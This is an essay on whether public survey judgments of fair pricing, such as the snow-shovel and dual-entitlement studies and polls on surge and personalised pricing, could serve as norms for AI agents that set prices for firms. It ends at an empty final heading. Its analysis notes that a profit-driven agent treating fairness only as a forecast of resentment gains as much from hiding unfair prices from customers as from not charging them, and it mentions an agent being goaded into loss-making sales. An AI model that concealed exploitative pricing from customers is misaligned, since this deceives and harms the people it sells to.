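# Public judgments of fair pricing as norms for AI agents that act for firms

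## The proposal and the terms it uses

Public judgments of fair pricing are the answers ordinary people give when researchers describe a firm's pricing decision and ask whether it is fair. Economists and psychologists have collected these answers since the 1980s, chiefly to explain why shops and employers pass up profits that textbook theory predicts they will take. Firms now hand some of the same decisions to AI systems, so the answers might also serve as norms for how an AI system may price, sell and bargain where its instructions don't settle the matter.

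Suppose a hardware shop sells snow shovels for $15 and uses software to set its prices. At six in the evening the software receives a forecast of heavy snow. The shop has forty shovels, no delivery can arrive before morning, and past sales suggest that all forty would sell at $20. The shop paid its wholesaler the usual amount for them. The owner has gone home, having told the software months ago to maximise profit within the law. The software can leave the price alone and sell out by nine. It can charge everybody $20, which would be a demand-driven price increase, meaning a rise because buyers want the good more, with no rise in the seller's costs. It could also limit each customer to one shovel, or charge more to customers whose purchase history suggests they are unlikely to look elsewhere. Which of these may the software do?

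### What AI agents decide for firms

A commercial AI agent is an AI system that sets prices, sells, buys or negotiates on behalf of a firm with some discretion. The firm is its principal, the party for whom an agent acts. A program that adds 30 percent to the wholesale cost is not one, because it has no discretion; whoever picked the 30 percent has already made the decision. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a much freer system, which takes a general instruction, such as to make a million dollars on a retail platform from a $100,000 stake, then forms a plan and enters into transactions to carry it out.

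Firms commonly use software to set prices. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) describes data-driven pricing as pervasive in airlines, loans, insurance, transport and retail. One form is dynamic pricing, which changes the price for everybody as demand, time or supply changes. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, charges people different prices based on data about them. In CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it*, Lindsay Owens, head of the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, warns that the single posted price, a norm in American shops since the 1860s, is "at risk of extinction".

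In *Your AI is already setting prices*, Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), two investors and a pricing adviser, observe that earlier systems recommended a price and left the decision to a person, while pricing agents change prices themselves, many times a day, with no human check at each step. They also cite a McKinsey survey in which only a minority of organisations were scaling up agents of any kind and most were still running pilots.

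The agents with the most freedom work in shops that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real-world conditions, runs as experiments. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, according to the company's account in Blooloop. Luna described slightly narrower authority to Sherwood News, saying that human managers must approve large spending, policy shifts and changes to opening hours. Prices apparently don't need approval. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that a customer who tried to haggle over a $75 hoodie made little progress and could not find out the margins. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a café in Stockholm where the company gave another agent a lease, a budget and full operational authority. Agents also bargained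 in Project Deal, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, where they listed goods, made offers and closed sales without human approval, though they acted for individual employees and not for firms.

A firm can already let an agent set its prices and keep no say in any individual price, which is all that the shovel case requires. This doesn't prove that agents run shops well. By September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described Andon Market as having no customers and "losing money fast".

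### What a profit instruction leaves open

The shop owner's instruction is less complete than it sounds. Unless an emergency statute applies, the shop may charge $20. The law does restrict particular practices. Candelon, Andres and Manchon describe one case in a second column, *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (2026). The US Justice Department sued RealPage, a vendor of rent-setting software, and a settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar the company from feeding competitors' current non-public data to its models. The law covers prices tailored to individuals less consistently. In *Algorithmic Price Fairness*, Grochowski (2026) judges the traditional tools, including disclosure duties and price caps, ill-suited to practices that rely on hidden correlations.

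People find much legal conduct unacceptable. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) concluded that many actions that are profitable in the short run and not obviously dishonest still strike people as unfair exploitation. Most later surveys are based on this study. Its first example is the shovel price rise, which 82 percent of respondents called unfair.

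"Profit" is not much clearer than "within the law", because the owner never said over what period to measure it. Candelon and colleagues describe a fashion platform whose system made 17,000 pricing decisions a day. Margins rose 8 percent in 21 days, but three months later sales were down 40 percent. The case illustrates the ambiguity, but it doesn't show that the prices caused the fall, because Candelon and colleagues do not name the platform or say what sales would have been otherwise. Two agents following the same instruction can set different prices on the night of the storm if one counts profit by the week and the other by the year. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an incomplete contract, because a principal cannot write down in advance what an agent should do in every circumstance, and neither can a designer who specifies an AI system's objective.

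People who fill such gaps bring their own preferences. Kahneman and colleagues thought that firms might price fairly to protect their reputation, or because customers will go to some trouble to punish unfair firms. They added that the individuals who decide for firms "may have a preference for acting fairly". Their evidence for that preference is indirect. On average, respondents guessed that 3.6 of ten garage mechanics would save a regular customer the cost of a needless part, and that 3.7 would do the same for a tourist. So the public believes that some mechanics show restraint even without the prospect of repeat business, but the survey did not measure what mechanics do. The paper also cites the West Coast gasoline shortage of 1920, when Standard Oil of California rationed fuel and held its price without any government requiring it. Company documents show that its officers were anxious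 to appear fair, which a concern for reputation explains at least as well as conscience does.

Still, a shopkeeper who would be embarrassed to charge $20 for a shovel keeps the price down only while she sets it herself. Software has only the norms that its training and instructions give it. An agent built on a language model does get some norms this way, because it has learned from a vast amount of human text and its developer has trained it further to be helpful and harmless. But nobody chose those norms with shovel prices in mind, and they can fit the job badly. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, the instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, said that its task was to "generate profits". Staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The people around the agent may not supply the missing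 norms either. Two of the three people who wrote *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* use the term "functional innocence" for a chain of defensible decisions after which everyone can sincerely say that they decided nothing.

The proposal is to take the missing norms from public judgments. These are attractive because they deal specifically with pricing, researchers have already measured many of them, and neither the firm nor the AI developer decides what they are.

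Using these judgments as norms means turning them into a value specification, which is a statement, dataset or scoring rule that defines acceptable conduct for an AI system. Examples include the statement "Do not raise the price of stock already on the shelf because of the weather", a file of a thousand pricing cases with the public's ratings attached, and a program that scores each price before the agent posts it. All of these are built from vignettes, which are short descriptions of cases that survey respondents rate. The shovel vignette has two sentences, one giving the old price and one giving the new price on the morning after the storm. A fairness judgment is a respondent's rating of the described action as fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair.

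These ratings are a fairly thin basis for a norm. Respondents in the original surveys gave them by telephone, in interviews of about ten minutes. A rating does not commit the respondent to voting for a law or shopping elsewhere, and the respondent might drop it after hearing the shopkeeper's side. Kahneman and colleagues claimed no normative status for their "rules of fairness" and used "it is fair" only as shorthand for what a substantial majority of the people they surveyed thought. They declined to treat the rules as norms, but anyone who gives those rules to an agent as instructions does treat them that way.

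### Three versions of the proposal

How large that step is depends on what the agent does with the judgments.

In the goal version, the agent pursues public approval. As the only goal, this would be impractical for a firm, since approval would probably peak if the agent gave the shovels away. A workable form would add approval to profit with some weight attached. The agent's choices would then depend mostly on that weight, and at any finite weight a large enough profit would outweigh the public's disapproval.

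The limit version keeps profit as the aim but confines the agent to actions that the public accepts. Suppose an action is allowed only if at least half of respondents find it acceptable. The agent then cannot charge $20, however much that would earn, and looks for the most profitable option that remains, perhaps charging $15 and selling one shovel per customer. The title of the 1986 paper, which refers to fairness as a constraint, fits this version best, although the paper describes firms and does not advise them.

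In the evidence version, the agent treats the judgments only as data on what customers will resent, and uses them to estimate what that resentment will cost. Selling forty shovels at $20 instead of $15 brings in an extra $200. If a share *q* of the buyers take their later business elsewhere, and each of them would have brought in *V* dollars of future profit, the rise costs 40 × *q* × *V*. It therefore pays whenever *q* × *V* is below $5. In the surveys by Kahneman and colleagues, 68 percent of respondents said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was closed. If *q* is 0.68, the shovel rise pays only if a customer's future business is worth less than about $7.35, so a neighbourhood shop should probably hold its price. (Fewer people may well switch than say they would, in which case the threshold is higher.) For a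 shop beside a motorway, whose customers are strangers passing through, *V* is close to zero and the agent should charge $20.

Resentment is little threat to a firm when its customers are strangers passing through, or when they cannot see what others pay. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* recounts that a dozen eggs at one Washington supermarket came up at four different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Instacart said the prices varied at random and did not draw on shoppers' personal data, and it stopped the tests less than two weeks after the findings came out. A shopper who sees only her own price has nothing to resent until somebody compares prices. An agent that treats fairness judgments purely as a forecast of resentment therefore gains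 as much from hiding unfair prices as from not charging them.

The three versions mostly agree when resentment would cost the firm a lot of money. They differ over customers who cannot go elsewhere, are uninformed or will never come back, and these are also the customers a preference for acting fairly would have protected.

### Who has proposed it, and what it would have to show

The evidence version is close to ordinary market research. No one appears to have explicitly advocated the goal or limit versions. They combine two largely separate literatures, survey research on fair pricing and AI alignment work on how to get AI systems to act as people intend.

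*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) put the snow shovel question to a language model as a stand-in for human respondents, and *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that models rank notions of fair division as people do but set a higher bar for calling a division "fair". Neither addresses what an agent that sells for a firm should do. The technical work on fair pricing algorithms does address what software should do, but it usually uses a different notion of fairness. *Learning Fair Demand Models*, for example, considers parity between social groups and a standard, named after the philosopher John Rawls, that focuses on whoever is worst off. Parity in price would allow a shop to charge $20 for a snow shovel after a snowstorm, as long as every customer paid the same.

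In a commentary for Fortune (2026), Ravi Dhar and Jon Iwata note that an agent that knows its customers well could charge each one close to the most they would pay, and ask whether companies will adopt principles for how far to go. Candelon and colleagues want firms to write a "pricing constitution" that sets which data an agent may use, how much prices may vary between groups of customers and when a human must approve a change. They leave the content of these rules to executives. Public judgments of fair pricing are one possible source for it.

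The work closest to the full proposal is probably *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu. They would have an AI system play the games that economists use to study people, such as dividing a sum of money with a stranger, and estimate from its choices how much it weighs its own gain against other concerns. Evaluators could compare the result with those of human players and train the system towards a chosen profile. This human benchmark is based on what people do with money at stake, whereas the pricing surveys record what people say about somebody else's shop. For agents that set consumer prices, Chen, Hansen and Lu also suggest the competitive price as a benchmark. In the shovel case, with forty shovels and a long queue, competition among sellers would push the price up, so an agent could meet the competitive benchmark by making the same price rise that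 most respondents condemn.

Whether public judgments would do better depends on four tests. First, judgments about separate cases have to yield a rule, because an agent will seldom meet a situation that matches a vignette. Second, agents have to be able to follow that rule when instructed to make money. Third, the judgments have to be stable enough across populations, wordings and years, and hard enough to manipulate, that the rule does not depend on who ran the survey. Fourth, the judgments need authority, which is a reason for a firm's agent to defer to them when its owner would rather it did not.

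The evidence version faces few problems because it doesn't need public judgments to have authority, and the agent can treat a shift in opinion as new data. It does require that people who call a price unfair actually stop buying from the firm. Unstable judgments are a bigger problem for the limit version. If respondents accept a price rise under one description and reject it under another, the agent has to know which description counts before it can set the price. Authority is the hardest test for both the goal and limit versions. Under either one, the owner of the shop beside the motorway would give up $200 that she could legally have kept without losing customers.

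## What people judged fair in the original pricing surveys

The snow shovel question comes from telephone surveys that Kahneman and colleagues ran in Toronto and Vancouver between May 1984 and July 1985. Interviewers called randomly selected residents in the evening and spoke to equal numbers of men and women. They described something that a shop, landlord or employer did, and the respondent chose one of four ratings, from completely fair to very unfair. Each question went to roughly 100 to 200 people. With 100 respondents, sampling error alone can move a result by up to ten percentage points in either direction. That is too little to overturn the 82 percent majority who judged the shovel price unfair, but it matters for some closer results.

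The published figures mostly merge the two favourable ratings into "acceptable" and the two unfavourable ones into "unfair", so they don't show how strongly people felt. A companion paper, *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986), gives the full breakdown for two cases. In one, the owner of a photocopying shop cuts an employee's hourly wage from $9 to $7 because unemployment has risen and other shops now pay $7. Of the 83 percent who judged this unfair, more than half chose "very unfair". In the other, a landlord whose costs have gone up raises the rent to cover them, although the tenant has a fixed income and would have to move. Three quarters of respondents accepted this, split about evenly between "completely fair" and "acceptable".

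No respondent heard more than five fairness questions. None heard two contrasting versions of the same case, because people who compare two cases notice differences that wouldn't affect their view of either case alone. In the companion paper's example, everybody prefers a week in Paris plus a dollar to a week in Paris, but if separate groups each rated one prize, their ratings would look the same. Shoppers usually see one price, without a contrasting version to compare, so answers from separate groups are probably the better guide to how customers react.

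### From separate cases to dual entitlement

The main results were as follows.

| What the firm did | The firm's position | Respondents | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm | Costs unchanged | 107 | 82% |
| Raised lettuce by 30 cents a head | Costs up 30 cents a head | 101 | 21% |
| Raised the price of peanut butter already in stock | Costs up on new stock only | 147 | 79% |
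| Kept the price of a table at $200 | Costs down $20 | 100 | 47% |
| Cut the price of a table by $20 | Costs down $40 | 102 | 21% |
| Added $40 to a tenant's monthly rent because the tenant had taken a job nearby | Costs unchanged | 157 | 91% |
| Cut wages by 5 percent | Making money | 195 | 77% |
| Cut wages by 5 percent | Losing money | 195 | 32% |

In the lettuce case, a transport mix-up causes a local shortage, and a grocer who has paid 30 cents more per head than usual charges 30 cents more. Although his customers are worse off, just as the shovel buyers are, 79 percent of respondents found the rise acceptable. A dislike of paying more therefore can't explain the shovel result. The two cases differ in the seller's gain, since the grocer earns the same on each head as before, while the hardware shop earns an extra $5 on each shovel. Sympathy for hard-up customers doesn't explain the pattern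 either, since many people sided with the landlord whose tenant would have to move.

The peanut butter case shows which costs people thought could justify a higher price. A grocer has several months' supply in the shop, hears that the wholesale price has gone up and immediately raises the price of the jars he already owns. Respondents thought this unfair, apparently because they looked at what the shop had paid for each jar, whereas an economist would say the jars are now worth more because replacing them costs more. Respondents were similarly strict about costs from elsewhere in the business. They thought it unfair for a landlord to raise a rent to make up for losing some other source of income, but 62 percent accepted higher rents in one of two otherwise identical buildings when its foundation had cost more to build.

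All of this would fit a cost-plus rule, under which the fair price is the seller's cost plus a fixed mark-up. Kahneman and colleagues expected people to follow this rule and tested it by asking about falling costs. They described a seller of $150 tables who saves $20 on each one, and collected 975 responses to eight versions of the story. The seller was a factory, a carpenter, a wholesaler or a shop, and the saving came from cheaper supplies or greater efficiency. The rule seemed most likely to hold when a wholesaler or shop got cheaper supplies, but even then only about a third of respondents wanted the full $20 passed on. About half said that fairness didn't require any price cut.

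The result was similar in the main survey, where 53 percent found it acceptable to keep the table at $200 after costs fell. With 100 respondents, that is too close to an even split to show that the public approves of firms keeping their savings. But the public doesn't clearly condemn the practice, as it would if people judged prices by a cost-plus rule.

Kahneman and colleagues summarise these results in a principle they call dual entitlement. People judge a new deal against a reference transaction, which is an earlier or usual deal with a reference price for customers and a reference profit for the firm. Under this principle, customers are entitled to the reference price and the firm to its reference profit. The firm may not raise its profit above the reference level by making its customers worse off. But when something threatens the reference profit, the firm may protect all of it at the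 customers' expense.

When only costs change, the highest price that customers should accept is *p* + max(0, *c′* − *c*), where *p* is the reference price, *c* is the unit cost when that price applied and *c′* is the unit cost now. For the shovels, *c′* equals *c*, so the ceiling stays at $15. The ceiling for lettuce rises by 30 cents. The ceiling for the peanut butter on the shelf doesn't change, because the shop bought those jars at the old cost. When the cost of a table falls by $20, the second term is zero and the ceiling stays at $200, so the factory may keep its price.

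Threats to profit other than costs also affected what people judged fair. The two wage cuts in the table differ only in whether the company had been making or losing money, and the share of people who called the cut unfair was 45 points lower when it had been losing money. The effect also appeared when people answered in their own words. One question described a gardener who paid his workers $7 an hour and learned that equally good workers would accept $6. When told his business was doing poorly, 67 percent of people said he could fairly replace his workers or bargain for lower pay, compared with 25 percent when told it was doing well.

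Much of the difficulty in applying the formula is choosing the reference price, which it takes as given. If the photocopying shop's employee leaves and the owner hires a replacement at $7, only 27 percent object, since the new worker has no claim to the old worker's wage. If a house painter moves into landscaping, where pay is lower, and cuts the same two assistants from $9 to $7, 37 percent object. Tenants likewise have a stronger claim when they renew a lease than when they sign a new one. Two people who accept dual entitlement can still disagree about a price, for example when a firm's competitors have already raised theirs and only one of the two people takes the competitors' price as the reference. The choice can also depend on wording, since more people accepted the end of a discount than an equal rise above list price. A price serves as the reference because it is normal, whether or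 not it was ever just, so the reference can change as people get used to new terms.

The rent case doesn't quite fit dual entitlement either. Under that principle, the rent increase is unfair for the same reason as the shovel price, since the landlord charges more although his costs haven't changed. But 91 percent of respondents called it unfair, the highest share among the reported pricing cases. Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to the landlord deliberately using one tenant's dependence on him, knowing that the tenant is now unlikely to move. Dual entitlement doesn't address singling people out. The rent case is also the closest the original surveys come to personalised pricing.

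### Shortages, auctions and monopoly

The shovel result seems to partly reflect a feeling that nobody should profit from other people's trouble, since a snowstorm is a minor emergency. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat, 2020) describes a test by Maxwell (1995), who asked 72 students in Florida about price rises after an increase in demand. When hardship had caused the increase, 86 percent called the price rise unfair, against 69 percent when the increase was an ordinary one. In the Canadian surveys, people also objected to higher prices when there was no emergency. When one grocer had the only Red Delicious apples in town and charged 25 percent extra for them, 63 percent objected, although every shop had plenty of other apples. A majority also thought it unfair for a popular restaurant to add $5 to Saturday night reservations.

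People objected even more to auctions. In one survey question, a shop that has been out of Cabbage Patch dolls for a month finds one in the storeroom before Christmas and announces that it will sell it to the highest bidder. Seventy-four percent of respondents called this unfair, though far fewer did when the proceeds went to charity. Kahneman and colleagues also asked 191 Vancouver residents to rank three ways of allocating scarce football tickets. Of these, 68 percent ranked the queue as fairest, 28 percent the lottery and 4 percent the auction. Economists would rank the three in the opposite order, because an auction gives the tickets to whoever will pay most and a queue wastes time.

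Limiting how much each customer can buy is far more popular. Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley (2021), in *Price Gouging in a Pandemic*, surveyed Americans in May 2020, when hand sanitiser was scarce. About 97 percent thought it fair for a supermarket to keep its price unchanged and sell one bottle per customer, while fewer than a fifth thought an auction fair.

People don't mind, however, when a house or a painting goes to the highest bidder, and they admire those who double their money on shares. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that sellers may charge whatever the market will bear for goods that have an active resale market, especially goods that people hold as a store of value. Someone who pays a high price for a house could resell it at a high price, so the buyer doesn't seem to have lost anything. This interpretation is plausible, but they report no vignette that tests it. It is also hard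 to apply, because people resell football tickets too, yet respondents still ranked the ticket auction last.

In another question, a grocery chain charges 5 percent more in the one town where it has no competitor, although its costs there are the same as elsewhere. This seemed unfair to 76 percent of respondents. Others were told the difference was 10 or 15 percent, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the first group. So people appear to have considered whether the chain was exploiting its position, but not how much. That fits dual entitlement, which sets a ceiling on fair prices but has no scale for how far a price exceeds it. Size could still matter, since each person heard only one figure and had nothing to compare it with, and 15 percent on groceries is a fairly modest difference.

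### Whether people act on these judgments

Most respondents said they would punish unfair firms. Besides the 68 percent who said they would switch drugstores over a price rise, 69 percent of a separate sample said they would leave a more convenient shop that discriminated against its older workers. But these were only stated intentions, and acting on them would have meant only a small inconvenience.

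In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 161 Cornell students chose how to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate, either $10 each or $18 for themselves and $2 for the other. Each then chose between splitting $10 evenly with a student who had divided the $20 evenly and splitting $12 evenly with one who had kept $18. Seventy-four percent chose the student who had divided evenly, though it meant a dollar less for themselves. Only some of the 161 students, picked at random, received the money. When the experimenters repeated the second choice with 32 students and paid all of them, 26 gave up the dollar.

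This is good evidence that many people will pay a little to avoid rewarding someone who treated a third person badly. It's weaker evidence about how people shop, because the students knew exactly what the other person had done, whereas a customer who sees a higher price usually can't tell whether the shop's costs have gone up. The students were also giving up part of a windfall.

There is little later evidence on whether people buy less from firms they consider unfair. Urbany, Madden and Dickson (1989), in *All's not fair in pricing*, studied reactions to fees at cash machines. Eyster and colleagues report that 52 percent of those who thought a 25-cent surcharge unfair would change banks, compared with 35 percent of the others. Most of the switching might have happened anyway, because people avoid higher prices whether or not they resent them. The survey covered only 40 people, so the 17-point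 difference could be chance. In survey and laboratory work by Piron and Fernandez (1995), which Eyster and colleagues also cite, people who found a firm's conduct unfair tended to buy less from it. Eyster and colleagues call the body of evidence small.

In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) found evidence that people answer hypothetical questions about fairness sincerely. They had 1,602 American adults divide earnings between pairs of described people. Some respondents knew that one of these people was real and that one respondent's decision would set that person's pay for a month, up to $5,700. Their choices were nearly identical to those of respondents for whom everything was hypothetical. But the respondents were dividing other people's money, so the study doesn't show whether people act on their stated views when deciding where to shop.

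Many people who call a price unfair don't want the authorities to do anything about it. Buccafusco and colleagues asked respondents both how fair each case was and whether the authorities should act. Across all their cases, about a third of the "unfair" ratings came from respondents who thought the authorities should do nothing, compared with fewer than a tenth of the "very unfair" ratings. The 1986 figures merge the two ratings, so they lose information that matters to anyone deciding how firmly to forbid something.

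### Later tests of the principle

People judged the shovel and lettuce cases very differently, but the cases also differ in the product, the occasion and the amount of money. A cleaner test varies only the reason for the price rise. In the cash machine study, 58 percent thought the surcharge was fair when higher costs justified it, and 29 percent thought so when they didn't.

In *Price Gouging or Market Forces?*, Snir, Levy and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger test of this kind, run in late 2020 with 904 respondents in the United States and 1,043 in Israel. Each respondent read about price rises of around 30 percent on five foods or household goods, each with one randomly chosen reason. In the American sample, 56 percent rejected rises due to higher demand and 46 percent rejected rises due to a supply problem. The Israeli figures were 82 and 68 percent. As dual entitlement predicts,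 more respondents rejected the demand-driven rises, but the gaps were only 10 points in the United States and 14 in Israel.

The experiment may understate the effect, because the supply version said that factories had temporarily closed rather than that the shop was paying more. A reader could reasonably conclude that the shop was taking advantage of a shortage, which is unfair under dual entitlement. Even so, 68 percent of the Americans rejected a supply-driven rise for toilet paper, so people may accept a reason for one product but not for another. *Who is the fairest of them all?* adds three experiments on where a cost increase came from and whether the firm could have controlled it. It shows that people can see a price rise as less fair even when higher costs justify it. The original lettuce case involved an accident that wasn't the grocer's fault.

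Snir and colleagues also included a version that gave no reason for the price increase. Respondents in both countries judged it almost exactly as harshly as an increase due to demand. A firm that raises its price to cover a real cost but doesn't explain why should therefore expect people to see it as opportunistic.

The weakest part of dual entitlement has been its claim that firms may fairly keep the savings when their costs fall. Eyster and colleagues describe a survey in which Kalapurakal, Dickson and Urbany (1991) told 189 American business students about a department store that buys a rug for $100 and sells it for $200. The cost rises to $120 and the store raises the price to $220. Then the cost falls back to $100. On a scale from −3 (extremely unfair) to +3 (extremely fair), returning to $200 scored +2.3 and staying at $220 scored −0.4.

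The students clearly preferred the price cut, but they rated the firm that kept the money close to neutral. They had also just read that the store passed on its cost increase, and that doubling the cost was standard practice. Kahneman and colleagues had anticipated this result, writing that people might follow a cost-plus rule if they considered rising and falling costs together. Konow (2001), whom Eyster and colleagues also cite, asked something closer to the original question. His American respondents put the fair price of a $150 table at $138 on average after its maker found supplies that cost $20 less. The average answer in Toronto had been $143. In both surveys the average respondent wanted the firm to share the saving and keep some of it, so Konow's result is not a clear rejection of dual entitlement. How much of the saving people want the firm to share may depend on culture. In *Dual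 Entitlement Revisited*, Chen, Bolton and colleagues (2020) found that people in collectivist cultures judged firms more harshly for keeping prices up.

Tarrahi, Eisend and Dost (2016), in *A meta-analysis of price change fairness perceptions*, pooled the research on motives. They confirmed that the reason for a price change affects how fair it seems, and found that a bad reason lowers perceived fairness more than a good one raises it. However, although its effect levels off for very large changes, the price change itself explained fairness ratings better than the motive did. This fits poorly with dual entitlement, which holds that a rise of any size is acceptable if costs have risen by as much. It suggests that a large increase will seem unfair to many people however well the firm justifies it.

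Two groups have repeated the shovel question, with opposite results. Frey and Pommerehne asked it in Switzerland and West Germany in 1987, and 83 percent of respondents called the price rise unfair, one percentage point more than in Canada. Buccafusco and colleagues asked 65 Americans the question online in its original wording in May 2020, and fewer than half called the rise unfair.

The survey's design may partly explain the American result. Each of those 65 people judged three prices, $15, $20 and $50, in random order, whereas the Canadians judged only the $20 price. Buccafusco and colleagues found that people are much more tolerant of a moderate rise after considering a large one. They also acknowledge that their online sample could have affected the result. They cannot separate these explanations from a real change in opinion between 1985 and 2020, or from a difference between Canadians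 and Americans. An agent allowed to do only what at least half of respondents accept could have charged $20 for the shovels based on the American figures, but would have had to keep the price at $15 based on the Canadian ones.

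## What people and lawmakers say about personalised and automated pricing

The shopkeeper in the 1986 surveys charges everyone the same price and changes it now and then. An AI agent can change the price many times a day and show each customer a different one.

*By Fair Means or Foul?*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, gives an example of dynamic pricing in which a frequent user of ride-hailing apps waited 20 minutes and saw the price of a trip fall from £25 to £13. Anyone else requesting the same trip at the same moment would presumably have seen the same fare. Salon (2026) illustrates personalised pricing with two online shoppers who see different prices for the same bag of lemons, $3.99 and $2.99, because the seller holds different data about them.

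Dual entitlement is hard to apply to both practices. When a fare changes throughout the day, no earlier fare stands out as the reference price. When prices are personal, the obvious reference is what the other customer pays, and the seller's costs can't explain the difference because they are the same for both customers. The same problem arises in the case of the landlord who raised one tenant's rent.

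It's unclear how common personalised pricing is. AsiaOne's *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026) cites a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The report found that firms selling tools that can tailor prices and promotions had at least 250 clients, but this figure doesn't show how many of them tailored prices to individuals. Dynamic pricing, in which prices respond to the market, is easier to measure. In surveys that the Bank of England describes in *This time it's personal*, 21 percent of British firms used dynamic pricing tools, and 31 percent expected to within a year.

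### Prices that move with demand

In April 2026 the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,183 American adults for Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026). Respondents were told that ride-hailing fares may go up after a concert or in bad weather, then asked which option best described how they felt about surge pricing. Forty-one percent thought the services should have to keep prices consistent regardless of demand. Another 32 percent would allow increases up to a fixed maximum, 6 percent would allow them without a maximum, and 21 percent were unsure.

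This judgment is milder than the one on snow shovels, but the question was about what companies should have to do rather than whether a price was fair. Many people who call a price unfair don't want the authorities to step in, so the 41 percent is probably lower than the share who find surge pricing unfair.

When Consumer Reports also asked who should get the extra money, 59 percent said most or all of it should go to the driver, 25 percent wanted an even split, and 2 percent said most or all should go to the company. Dual entitlement would predict something like this, since people object to the firm gaining at the customer's expense.

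The 31 people in the Which? focus groups reasoned in much the same way. They were fairly tolerant of surge fares because higher fares bring out more drivers, and hostile to dynamic pricing of concert tickets because only the seller seemed to benefit. They were especially unhappy when a price rose after they had joined a queue or thought they had secured it. Which? suggests that Britain ban price rises during a transaction, as the Australian government intends to do. Four focus groups can't show how common these views are, but they suggest a rule an agent could easily follow, which is never to raise a price on someone who is already buying.

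Shoppers have less experience of dynamic pricing in ordinary shops. In a survey of 2,011 Americans for the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Loyalty Has a Price Tag* (2025), 52 percent disliked it. Most also said they would switch retailers for a 20 percent discount, so a firm that loses customers over its pricing methods might win many of them back with discounts.

### Prices that depend on personal data

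Campaigners for bans have paid for many of the recent polls on personalised pricing, and these report large majorities against it. In Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026), nearly 80 percent of voters called it unfair for companies to set prices using personal data, and 76 percent supported efforts to end the practice. The United Food and Commercial Workers, a union that opposes digital price tags, paid for GBAO's *Voters Say No To Digital Price Tags & Surveillance Pricing* (2026). The 1,000 registered voters surveyed favoured banning both digital price tags and surveillance pricing by 67 to 26 percent. Because the proposal combined the two, respondents who objected to only one could not say so.

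Talker Research, a polling company, got a more divided answer from 2,000 Americans in December 2025. Sixty-two percent were somewhat or very concerned about online retailers charging shoppers different prices based on data such as their browsing, location and past purchases. But only 37 percent thought personalised pricing was less fair than fixed pricing, while 30 percent thought it was fairer and 33 percent saw no difference. The gap between 37 and 80 percent is too large to be sampling error. Unlike a plain question about using personal data, the comparison offered a middle answer and let people weigh a possible discount against a possible surcharge.

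Most of these opinions are also first reactions. In a poll reported in the American Economic Liberties Project's *New Poll* (2026), 78 percent of likely Colorado voters favoured banning personalised prices and wages, although nearly three quarters had heard little or nothing about the practice. The same campaign group paid for three focus groups. According to Lake Research Partners' *Key Findings from Focus Groups on Surveillance Pricing* (2026), some participants knew about dynamic pricing of flights and hotels, but almost nobody knew that a price could depend on personal data.

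People disliked personalised pricing before the current campaign, and not only because of how it uses data. *Does everyone have a price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) reports two representative surveys in the Netherlands, with 1,233 and 1,202 respondents. According to *Personalised Pricing* (2025), the first survey avoided the term "price discrimination" in case it prejudiced the answers, and instead explained that two people visiting the same web shop at the same time might see different prices for the same product. A vast majority found this unfair, but some pricing practices that firms have used for decades were almost as unpopular.

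People accept some price differences between customers, particularly when the seller presents them as discounts. Consumer Reports told respondents that ride-hailing services sometimes offer different discounts on similar trips, and asked which reasons for this were acceptable. Respondents could choose more than one.

| Reason for a different discount | Found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| The customer's habits, such as how often they use the service | 52% |
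| Membership of another loyalty programme | 45% |
| Living locally rather than visiting | 27% |
| Destination, such as an expensive hotel or a motel | 16% |
| Paying with a business or a personal card | 11% |
| Other personal data, such as gender, income or type of device | 9% |
| No reason is acceptable | 18% |

All of these discounts require the company to know something about the customer, so people evidently don't object to every use of personal data. The popular discounts reward something the customer has chosen to do, while most of the unpopular ones depend on a guess about what the customer can afford. People also seem stricter about personal data than about timing. 38 percent would let fares rise with demand, but only 9 percent accepted even a discount based on income, gender or device. The two questions were worded differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points.

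A price difference is a discount or a surcharge depending on which price the seller calls normal. The lemon seller could list the bag at $3.99 and take a dollar off for the second shopper, or list it at $2.99 and add a dollar for the first, and each would pay the same either way. In an experiment by the consultancy Dectech, reported in *Dynamic Pricing*, all 1,166 respondents considered a case where they paid the higher of two prices. They rated it as fairer when the explanation stressed that the price was lower at other times. That experiment concerned timing, and discounts based on personal data may be harder to defend. Groundwork Collaborative reports that support for loyalty programmes "plummets" when people learn how the programmes use their data.

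### Whether it matters that an algorithm sets the price

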